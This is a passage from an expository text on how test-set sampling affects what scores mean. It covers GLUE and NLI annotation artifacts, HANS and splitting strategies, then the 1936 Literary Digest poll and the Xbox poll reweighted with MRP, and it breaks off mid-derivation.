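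Model rankings can change even when the test items stay the same. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its results with those of HELM, a public suite of language-model evaluations. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where a program marked free-form answers by exact match, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples that showed models the expected format. These figures are rough because the comparison involved just three models, so swapping two adjacent models lowers a benchmark's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Still, adding more questions would not remove a difference caused by the prompts.

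The defence also doesn't help people who need more than a ranking. A clinic deciding whether to use a classifier has to know its error rate on the clinic's own patients. Claims that models have overtaken humans are also doubtful, although they look like rankings, because people and models do not find the same images difficult. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the CIFAR-10 images that models most often got wrong. On average, the students did 0.8 points better on the new images than on the old, while every model had lost accuracy on the new test set as a whole. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model could beat people on one test set and lose to them on another, even if the models rank in the same order on both.

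## GLUE: nine language tasks with unlike test sets

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines nine English-language datasets that various teams had already collected for other purposes. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) brought them together with an online leaderboard that ranked models by a single average score. By 2020, leading models had little room left to improve on the benchmark, and it is now mostly of historical interest. But its test sets are frankly documented and very different from one another, so GLUE is still useful for showing how weakly a test set's size can be related to its representativeness.

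### Nine datasets and one average

Wang and colleagues wanted to reward models that could transfer knowledge of language between tasks, so they chose tasks that varied in size, source and difficulty.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Source of the text | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | Linguistics books and articles | 8,500 | 1,000 |
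| SST-2 | Is this opinion positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Do these sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| QQP | Do these questions mean the same? | Quora, a question-and-answer site | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are these sentences? | Headlines, captions and other text | 7,000 | 1,400 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Ten genres of speech and writing | 393,000 | 20,000 |
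| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | News and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Is this the right reading of a pronoun? | Fiction books (test set) | 634 | 146 |

For CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, the creators of the data gave Wang and colleagues unpublished test labels. Researchers had to upload their models' answers to the GLUE website, which accepted two submissions a day. These rules helped keep the test data independent of the models.

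The tasks varied more in how well they met the condition that test items come from the right distribution. CoLA's test set combines sentences from the same sources as the training data with sentences from other sources, and GLUE reports one score for both. RTE pools data from four separate contests. For QNLI, Wang and colleagues split an existing reading test into question-sentence pairs, then selected pairs for difficulty. They kept every pair in which the sentence most similar to the question was not the answer, and added an equal number in which the answer was the most similar sentence but another came close. A QNLI score therefore measures performance on a population of pairs created by this filter.

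The overall score is the average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two measures, GLUE averages those first. Because every task counts equally, one WNLI item changes the overall score by 0.08 points. One item changes WNLI accuracy as much as about 2,700 items change QQP accuracy.

### The largest test set and the smallest

QQP has 390,965 test pairs and WNLI has 146. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% margins of error of 0.2 points for QQP and 11.2 points for WNLI. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) lists the best accuracies as of May 2020 as 91.0% on QQP and 94.5% on WNLI. At those accuracies, the normal approximation gives margins of 0.09 and 3.7 points.

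Comparisons between two models are more precise than this because both answer the same items, and only the items on which they disagree affect the result. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest true improvement over the best model that each test set would detect 80% of the time. This threshold was 0.11 points for QQP and 5.26 for WNLI. Papers that claimed a new record reported average gains of 0.36 points on QQP, above the threshold, and 1.72 on WNLI, below it. MRPC and SST-2 were also too small to detect the gains that researchers were claiming on them, a problem that larger test sets would have solved.

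They would not have solved QQP's other problem. About 37% of its question pairs are duplicates (two questions with the same meaning), but Wang and colleagues observed that the proportion differs between the training and test sets. The effect is visible in their results for a simple neural network. On the *development set*, a held-out portion that researchers use for tuning, the network had an accuracy of 85.3% and an *F1 score* of 82.0. On the test set, its accuracy fell to 81.7% and its F1 score to 61.4.

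F1 combines the share of duplicates that the model finds with the share of its "duplicate" answers that are right. Let π be the share of pairs that are duplicates, t the share of duplicates that the model recognizes, and f the share of other pairs that it wrongly calls duplicates. Then

F1 = 2πt / (π + πt + (1 − π)f)

If π is 0.37 in the development set, the accuracy and F1 score there imply that t is about 0.90 and f about 0.18. If only 15% of the test pairs were duplicates and the model recognized each kind of pair as well as before, its accuracy would be 83.5% and its F1 score 62. A change of mix alone could thus explain nearly all of the fall in F1.

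The 391,000 test pairs give the score for only one mix of questions. A website with a different mix can estimate its own score by weighting t and 1 − f to match that mix, if both rates stay the same there. On an even mix, for example, the same network would be correct about 86% of the time.

WNLI also has a small test set that doesn't match its training set. The task comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. Several items can therefore come from one sentence, so the test set has fewer than 146 independent items, although it has 146 in total. The training set is balanced between the two answers, but 65% of the test items have the answer "no". None of the models Wang and colleagues trained did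 better than always answering "no".

The development set shares some hypotheses with the training set but gives them the opposite answers, so a model that has memorized the training data gets those items wrong. One model scored 9.9%. The development set has 71 items, according to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the data, so the model got seven right. Random guessing would get about 35 right. Even with so few items, chance is a very unlikely explanation for a score this low.

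A test set can be large or small, and can match the training data or not, in any combination:

| Test set | Items | 95% margin by Hoeffding's inequality (points) | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.2 | Different share of duplicates |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 1.4 | Same five genres |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 1.4 | Five other genres |
| WNLI | 146 | 11.2 | Different mix of answers |

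### A mismatch by design

MNLI is the only task in the table whose creators planned the mismatch. It tests *natural language inference*, in which a model must say whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise* (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and government documents, but put only five of the genres in the training set. The *matched* test set has new premises from those five, and the *mismatched* test set has premises from the other five. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets shows how much its performance drops when the source of the text changes.

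ESIM, the best of Williams and colleagues' three models, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. With about 10,000 items in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of 1.2 points either way. The team expected the gap to grow as models learned to fit the training genres better. By May 2020, according to Card and colleagues' list, the best scores had risen to 91.6% and 91.3%, and the gap was still within the margin of error.

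These results do not show that the models could cope with every change of text. Among the five training genres, ESIM's accuracy ranged from 67.9% on articles from the magazine *Slate* to 74.8% on government documents, a larger gap than the one between the "matched" and "mismatched" test sets. Some of the unseen genres also closely resembled training genres. For example, a simpler model trained only on telephone calls did slightly better on face-to-face conversations than on telephone calls.

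Shifting from MNLI to SNLI had a much larger effect. SNLI is an older inference dataset from Stanford that takes its premises from photo captions. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on it but only 60.7% after training on MNLI. The small gap between MNLI's two test sets is good evidence about the effect of changing the source of the premises, which is the change Williams and colleagues made. They kept the same source of hypotheses for all ten genres, a pool of 387 paid workers who followed similar instructions.

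### Answers without the question

The workers saw a premise and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that people who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), they trained a simple text classifier to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. Nobody can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common answer.

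| Test set | Always the commonest answer (%) | Classifier that sees only the hypothesis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 |

To contradict a premise, workers often added "not", "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a purpose, which made those hypotheses longer. For entailed ones, they made the premise vaguer, so a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the SNLI instructions. In the example given there, the entailed sentence describes two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence has puppies running "to catch a stick".

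The classifier lost only 1.6 points on MNLI's mismatched genres. The same clues appear in both the matched and mismatched test sets, which helps explain why the mismatched set caused so little alarm. A random split also fails to reveal these clues, because it puts sentences that contain them in both the training and test data.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into "easy" items, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. DIIN, the strongest inference model they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI's matched set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the field had overestimated its models.

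It is less clear by how much, because the hard items are those on which the clues are missing or misleading, so they are no more representative than the full set. Deleting the easy items does not repair a dataset either. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers. Gururangan and colleagues emphasize that no single item is wrong and that the fault lies in the distribution of items. But nobody can say what the correct distribution is. Wang and colleagues call inference "a task with no natural input distribution", because people do not normally sort pairs of sentences into three categories.

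### HANS and the rare cases

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a subtler fault, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. This assumption gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

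In MNLI's training data, they found 2,158 cases that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. If the test data resemble the training data, a test set of 9,800 items has six or seven contradicting cases. A model that always follows the rule would get all of these wrong but lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A larger test set drawn the same way would not change this, because the share of contradicting cases would stay about the same.

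McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test in which such cases were common. They wrote 30 sentence templates for this rule and two narrower versions of it, half agreeing with the rule and half contradicting it, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. The four models they tested had all done well on MNLI. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it did not. One of the four was BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was then among the best available. It scored 0% on pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

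HANS is hard for people too, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the models' errors. People recruited online scored 76%, well below the 92% human accuracy that another study reported for MNLI. But their accuracy was almost the same whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), while nearly all of the models' errors were on examples where the right answer was not "entailment".

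The 30,000 sentences in HANS come from 30 templates, so they are far from independent, and they are not a sample of anything people write. This does little harm to the conclusion, because McCoy and colleagues were testing whether models behave as if they follow a particular rule, rather than estimating how often models fail in ordinary text. An unrepresentative test was better than a random one for detecting that behavior.

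They also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples like those in HANS. It then did very well on HANS, though it may have partly memorized the templates, since it only sometimes transferred to new kinds of sentence. Its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone who looked only at that score would have thought the two versions of BERT were nearly identical.

### Splitting by annotator

If the trouble comes from the habits of the people who write the items, one remedy is to put each writer's sentences in either the training data or the test data, but not both. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tried this on MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people had written most of the questions in both multiple-choice datasets, including one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

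For each dataset, they chose five groups of five less productive annotators. They tested BERT on each group's items after training it on everyone else's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points, though the individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 7, and on MNLI from a loss of 5 to a gain of 3.

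A drop could also mean that some people write harder items. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's items into the training set. If the items were just hard, a few examples should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been unfamiliar with the annotator's style. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests differences in difficulty explain most of the variation there.

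GLUE does fairly well in this experiment because MNLI, the only one of its tasks that Geva and colleagues examined, depended less on any one annotator. MNLI had 380 annotators and over 400,000 items. However, its annotators still shared the habits that Gururangan and colleagues found, and splitting the data by annotator cannot remove a habit that nearly all of them have.

### Random splits or new samples

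Language-processing researchers were meanwhile arguing about whether to use random splits at all. Many datasets have a *standard split*, which one team chose and others have used ever since. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) worried that years of reuse had rewarded programs that happened to suit one test set. Using articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, they retrained six programs, published between 2000 and 2018, that label words with their parts of speech.

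On the standard split, every program was significantly better than its predecessor. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of the same articles and tested each comparison again, with a stricter threshold because of the repeated tests. Most of the differences remained significant in at least 19 of the 20. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten an older program called LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22%, was significantly better in only one. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was significantly better in none and did worse in 14. Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone claiming a new record test their program on many random splits.

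They also noticed that accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, and suggested that shared vocabulary was the reason. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the whole test set. A random split of sentences puts such an article's vocabulary in both the training and test sets, just as a random split of TIMIT puts each speaker's utterances in both.

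Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that this optimism was the real problem. People want to run language programs on text that nobody has collected yet. For seven tasks, the researchers compared random splits with new samples of similar text, such as articles from another news service or tweets from the following day. They scored most tasks by the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

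| Task | Random splits | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.450 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.279 |
| Classifying news headlines | 0.681 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis in tweets | 0.125 | 0.091 |

Random splits were also too optimistic on the remaining two tasks, which used other measures. Søgaard and colleagues then tried deliberately biased splits, testing on the longest sentences or on a cluster of sentences unlike the rest. These estimates were closer to the results on new samples, but even the cluster-based splits overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks. They recommended collecting several independent test sets or, where that is impossible, using several biased splits.

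The weight these figures deserve depends on what counts as similar text. The two largest drops came from replacing one collection of books with Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. The drop for the next day's tweets was far smaller. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that the part-of-speech result may partly reflect different annotators.

The two papers are largely about different claims. Comparing two programs on twenty random splits tests whether one program's lead depends on how the corpus was divided, but it doesn't measure how either performs on text outside that corpus. Søgaard and colleagues have the stronger argument about forecasts, and one of their results also affects comparisons. Removing one component from their part-of-speech program lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927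 to 0.930, so a researcher who relied on random splits would have kept the component.

Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the method to repeated splits of several datasets, using a statistical model to estimate the probability that one program outperforms another. As Søgaard and colleagues quote them, the estimates hold if the datasets are "a representative sample of a coherent population of data sets". The method therefore still relies on an assumption about sampling, but of datasets rather than sentences.

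### Can nine tasks stand for language?

GLUE's name and overall score suggest that it measures language understanding in general. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite set of tasks could support that claim. They compared GLUE and ImageNet to the museum in a *Sesame Street* book, which is supposed to show everything in the world and has rooms for categories such as carrots and things found on a wall.

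Raji and colleagues' argument about GLUE is fundamentally about sampling. Wang and colleagues collected about 30 task proposals by informally surveying colleagues, and rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so there was no sampling frame to draw them from. Raji and colleagues call the tasks in such benchmarks "samples of convenience". They note that GLUE omits *pragmatics*, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, and that text-only tests leave out much of what people use to understand each other. In their view, adding more tasks would not make the benchmark cover language understanding as a whole.

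GLUE's defenders usually reply, as ImageNet's do, that a benchmark only has to compare systems. Raji and colleagues partly agree. They define a benchmark as a shared framework for comparing methods, and they don't deny that GLUE was useful for this. BERT's success, first demonstrated on GLUE, is a strong example of that usefulness.

But a ranking can change with the mix of tasks, just as it can with the mix of images. In Wang and colleagues' results, a network that used pretrained word representations called ELMo scored 66.4 overall, and GenSen, a general-purpose sentence encoder, scored 66.2. The network led only because of CoLA, a grammar-judgment task that counts for a ninth of the total, where it scored 35.0 to GenSen's 7.7. Without CoLA, GenSen would have led by 73.5 to 70.4. More test items would not settle how much, if at all, judging grammar should count toward the total.

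The reply also does not justify what people later claimed. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this a milestone "toward general AI". A ranking of models on eight tasks does not support that claim. Wang and colleagues had been more careful with part of GLUE. They also supplied 1,100 hand-made diagnostic examples, and warned that scores on these would not reflect overall performance and were suitable for comparing models, not types of example.

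### What came after

The best model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 70.0 overall on GLUE. Within two years, the leading models were above 90% on all seven accuracy-scored GLUE tasks in Card and colleagues' list. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with more varied formats, including four question-answering tasks, but models took little longer to overtake the human scores on it than on GLUE.

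Later benchmarks changed the tasks more than the sampling. Researchers now often add targeted tests like HANS, but a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that convenience samples were still common. Replacing crowd workers with language models did not remove the clues either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), three language models wrote the hypotheses, and classifiers that saw only those hypotheses could still predict many of the answers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns that differ from those of crowd workers.

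*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples whose answers a model can guess from the hypothesis alone. Switching the method off lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. SNLI's test set is a poor measure of the method's benefit, because relying on clues in the hypothesis raises a model's score there.

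## The 1936 Literary Digest poll and the 2012 Xbox poll

The bias of a benchmark score is hard to measure because nobody knows a model's true accuracy on all the sentences it might be given. Pollsters can soon check their estimates against an election result. Two American polls each collected a huge number of answers from people who did not resemble the electorate. The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 missed by 18 percentage points. A 2012 poll of Xbox users came within one point after a statistical correction. A simpler correction of the same kind removes only about a third of the *Digest* poll's error.

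### Ten million cards

In 1936, the *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, mailed ballot cards to ten million people. It took most of the names from telephone directories and car registration lists. According to Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, an online statistics exercise, 2,376,523 people replied. About 54% of them supported Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, and 41% supported the president, Franklin Roosevelt. In the election, Roosevelt won 60.8% of the vote to Landon's 36.5% and carried every state except Maine and Vermont.

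Chance explains almost none of the *Digest*'s error. For a simple random sample of 2,376,523 voters, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of 0.09 points, and the normal approximation gives 0.06. The actual error in Landon's share was 17.9 points. A simple random sample of about seven people would typically have an error that large, so the *Digest*'s effective sample size was about seven.

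George Gallup used a far smaller sample than the *Digest*. Roosevelt won 523 electoral votes. *Time* magazine had reported before the result that Gallup gave him 477, while the *Digest* gave him 161.

### The list and the people who answered

The usual explanation is that the sampling frame overrepresented Republicans, because people with telephones and cars during the Depression were better off than average and more likely to vote Republican. Gallup promoted this account throughout his career, and it entered the textbooks. But three-quarters of the people who received a card did not return it, and this can also cause error through *nonresponse bias*, which occurs when the people who answer differ, on the question asked, from those who don't.

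A Gallup survey from May 1937 makes it possible to separate the two causes. Interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had sent it back. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and found that most owners of cars or telephones had voted for Roosevelt. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed the answers, weighting them to match the known election result and response to the *Digest*. The table gives his estimates, which count only votes for the two main candidates.

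| Group | Roosevelt (%) | Landon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the card (24% of the list) | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| Did not return it (76% of the list) | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| Everyone on the list | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Actual voters | 62.5 | 37.5 |

Roosevelt's share was 62.5%, but the *Digest* poll put it at 42.9%, an error of 19.6 points. His share among everyone on the *Digest*'s list was 56.6%, so the *Digest* would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. The list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for the other 13.7. About 31% of Landon's supporters on the list returned their cards, compared with 18% of Roosevelt's.

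Squire had also reached that last conclusion, but he attributed 11 points to the list and only 7 to nonresponse. Lusinchi rejects this split because 64% of the card recipients in the 1937 poll said they had replied, when the true figure was 24%. Without a correction for this overreporting, the estimate for the whole list gives too much weight to Landon's keen supporters and makes the list look more Republican than it was.

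Lusinchi's split is rough as well. The 1937 poll did not use random selection, and only 764 of its respondents were in this part of the analysis. He could check the repliers' votes against the *Digest*'s totals, but no such totals existed for the nonrespondents, so he assumed that their figures needed the same correction. Without that correction, the nonrespondents would be 66.1% for Roosevelt, and the list would account for only about 2 of the 19.6 points. That would make the case against the textbook story stronger.

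Other evidence also suggests that nonresponse biased the poll. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, the *Digest* mailed cards to between a third and all of the registered voters, a much better sampling frame, and Landon still led among the replies. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a student named Don Cahalan telephoned a random sample of the people on the *Digest*'s list and interviewed 80% of the sample. Those he interviewed had split 47% to 53% between Roosevelt and Landon, within sampling error of the city's even vote, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely to have returned their cards. Thies (2017) describes an 1896 poll in which local postmasters handed out postcards to voters in alphabetical order. This avoided the problem of telephone and car lists, but nonresponse still produced "fantastical" results.

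### Why the earlier successes misled

The *Digest* had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. In its final report, *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), it pointed to this record and described its figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". During the 1928 campaign, *Time* had explained that people took the poll seriously because it had forecast Calvin Coolidge's electoral votes in 1924 with 99.44% accuracy.

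Naming the winner is an easy test of a poll when one candidate is far ahead. In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer compared the magazine's state-by-state figures with the results. The 1928 poll overestimated the Republican share in every state, by about 7 points on average. Herbert Hoover, the Republican, won easily, so the bias favored the actual winner and led the *Digest* to miscall only four states.

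The 1932 poll had an average error of only 0.3 points in the Republican share, which gave people good reason to trust the method. But the result depended on who chose to reply as well as on the mailing list, and who replied could change between elections. In 1932, the unpopular president was a Republican, so discontented Democrats may have cancelled out the list's Republican lean. Lusinchi argues that in 1936, opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to register their anger. The response rate rose from 15% in 1932 to 24% in 1936, yet the error was much larger.

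Subtracting the previous election's error would therefore have helped little. When Chance and colleagues tried it state by state, Roosevelt's predicted total rose by only 35 electoral votes.

The *Digest*'s editors knew that nonresponse could mislead them. In 1932, they noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning their cards, and correctly expected Roosevelt to win both states despite the poll's figures. In 1936, they suspected that the poll overstated Landon's share in these states, but still concluded that he would win. The poll's error exceeded 30 points in both states.

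### Neyman's argument for random selection

Two years before the Literary Digest poll, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman explained what a sample needs for its margin of error to be meaningful. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) recounts that statisticians at the time treated random selection and *purposive selection* as roughly equal. In purposive selection, an expert chooses groups that together resemble the population on known characteristics.

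Neyman's main example of purposive selection came from Italy. The statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census before the original forms were destroyed, and chose 29 of the country's 214 districts to match its main characteristics. They had considered drawing districts at random, but calculated that 29 random districts would have only about an 8% chance of an average income within 1.5% of the national figure. Neyman remarked that the choice to sample districts seemed to have ruled out random selection in advance. The same fraction of Italy's 8,354 communes would have allowed more than 1,100 random draws. The 29 districts matched the country on the averages used to choose them, but Gini and Galvani found large differences on other characteristics.

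Neyman recommended dividing the population into groups, called *strata*, and drawing at random within each one. Let stratum h contain a share W_h of the population, and let x̄_h be the average of n_h random draws from it. The estimate for the whole population and its variance are

x̄ = Σ W_h · x̄_h  and  Var(x̄) = Σ W_h² · σ_h² / n_h

where σ_h² is the variance within stratum h. (The variance formula ignores a small correction for draws without replacement.) The strata use the same expert knowledge as purposive selection, but much less depends on whether the knowledge is right. Suppose that half the voters live in cities, where 80% support a candidate, and half in the country, where 20% do. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a typical error of 1.6 points. With 500 random draws from each half, the typical error falls to 1.3 points. If the two halves had turned out to vote alike, the strata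 would have gained nothing, but the estimate would still have been unbiased.

Purposive selection lacks this protection. It works only if groups that match the population on the chosen characteristics also match it on the characteristic being studied, and an analyst cannot tell from the sample alone whether they do. With random selection, an analyst can calculate a margin of error without prior beliefs about the population. Neyman called the resulting range a *confidence interval*. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Neyman's paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

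The 1936 election did not test his argument, although people often describe it as a victory for scientific sampling. Gallup's interviewers had to fill quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and income, but they largely chose whom to approach. This was closer to purposive selection than to random sampling, and Gallup's forecast of Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 6.8 points too low. Lusinchi estimates that the *Digest*'s forecast would have been about as accurate as Gallup's if everyone on its list had replied.

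Neyman's guarantee also requires the selected people to answer. In the United States, response rates for polls that dial random telephone numbers fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. The blog post *The Xbox before its time* (2021) argues that all polls are non-probability samples once nonresponse is counted as part of the selection, and that statisticians should teach the *Digest* poll as a lesson in adjustment.

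### Reweighting the Digest's replies

The *Digest* also asked on its cards how people had voted in 1932. *The Nation*, another magazine, pointed out that the answers could be used to make a careful forecast, and the *Digest* printed the remark in its final report as a compliment. In 2017, the statisticians Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick used those answers to weight the replies.

Their method weights the cards by comparing the respondents' reported votes in 1932 with the actual result. Of the respondents who said they had voted for a candidate that year, 50.7% reported a Republican vote, but the actual Republican share was 39.7%. Each 1932 Republican voter's card therefore gets a weight of 39.7/50.7, or 0.78. Democratic voters were underrepresented, so their cards get a weight of 1.20, and the cards of people who had voted for other parties get 2.23. For people who had not voted or left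 the question blank, Lohr and Brick used weights of 0.87 for Landon's supporters and 1.13 for Roosevelt's.

With these weights, Runestone Academy's calculation gives Landon 1,133,323 votes and Roosevelt 1,117,971. Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote rises from 42.9% to 49.7%, still just short of a majority. He leads only when the weights are calculated separately for each state. Ten states, including New York and California, then switch to him, giving him 276 of the 531 electoral votes. Lohr and Brick reported that the weighted poll would have predicted the right winner, but they stressed that a very large bias remained. The national error fell only from 19.6 points to 12.8.

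In the weighted counts, 26% of respondents who had voted Democratic in 1932 and now supported one of the two main candidates had moved to Landon, while only 13% of the equivalent Republicans had moved to Roosevelt. Weighting corrects the number of 1932 Democrats in the sample, but it relies on those who replied being typical of all 1932 Democrats. If a quarter of all 1932 Democrats had left Roosevelt, his share of the vote should have fallen unless new voters supported him almost unanimously. Instead, his share rose from 57.4% in 1932 to 60.8% in 1936. Most likely, Democrats who had turned against Roosevelt were much keener to reply than those who had not, though some people may also have misreported their earlier vote.

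Weighting by wealth would have had the same problem. Among people on the list who owned both a car and a telephone, Lusinchi estimates that 34.5% of Landon's supporters replied, compared with 16.9% of Roosevelt's. Even if this group had split evenly between the candidates, 67% of their replies would have favoured Landon.

### The Xbox poll

For the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, anyone using an Xbox could answer a short daily poll on it. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

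The correction relies on *poststratification*, which divides the sample into groups, or *cells*, after the data are collected and weights each cell by its share of the population. Suppose 45% of men and 55% of women support Obama. A sample that is 93% male would put his support at 45.7%. Weighting men as 47% of the total and women as 53% gives 50.3%.

Sex alone was not enough, so Wang and colleagues used eight characteristics: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. Together they define 176,256 cells, or about one for every two respondents. An average of two people is useless as an estimate, and many cells had nobody in them at all. The method that deals with this is called *multilevel regression and poststratification*, and it has three steps:

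1. Define the cells, and record which one each respondent belongs to.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts support in every cell, including the empty ones.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the electorate.

In the second step, one model predicts whether a person supports either of the two main candidates, and another predicts whether a person who does will choose Obama:

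Pr(Obama) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁v + b_state + b_education + b_sex + b_age + b_race + b_party + b_ideology + b_2008 vote)

Here v is Obama's share of the vote in the person's state in 2008, and logit⁻¹(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The model has 74 b terms, one for each category, instead of a separate figure for each of the 176,256 cells. The prediction for an older woman in Wyoming is based on the model's estimates for women, older people and Wyoming. The b terms for each characteristic come from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width is estimated from the data. This pulls the estimate for a category with few respondents towards zero, so a few unusual answers cannot move it far.

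In the third step, if cell j contains N_j voters and the model predicts support ŷ_j, the final estimate is

ŷ = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j

Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from 2008 exit poll interviews with 101,638 people. They did not use the 2012 exit poll because a forecaster would not have had it before the election.

On the day before the election, the corrected estimate was 0.6 points from Obama's actual share, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 7,000 people. A single result may be partly luck, so estimates for smaller groups give a broader test. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points and the median 1.8. Among women aged 65 and over, who were very rare in the Xbox sample, the estimate for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

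The Xbox poll relied on data from other polls. The cell sizes came from an exit poll, whose organizers had tried to interview a cross-section of voters. Wang and colleagues used traditional polls from three earlier elections to turn voting intentions into a forecast of electoral votes. That forecast gave Obama an 88% chance of winning and a median of 312 electoral votes; he won 332.

### What has to hold inside each cell

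Poststratification gives an unbiased estimate if the people who answer in each cell are like a random sample of everyone in it. Let μ_j be the true level of support in cell j, and m_j the expected level among the people in it who answer. If the cell sizes are right and the estimate for each cell is simply the average of its answers, the bias that remains after weighting is

Σ (N_j / N) · (m_j − μ_j)

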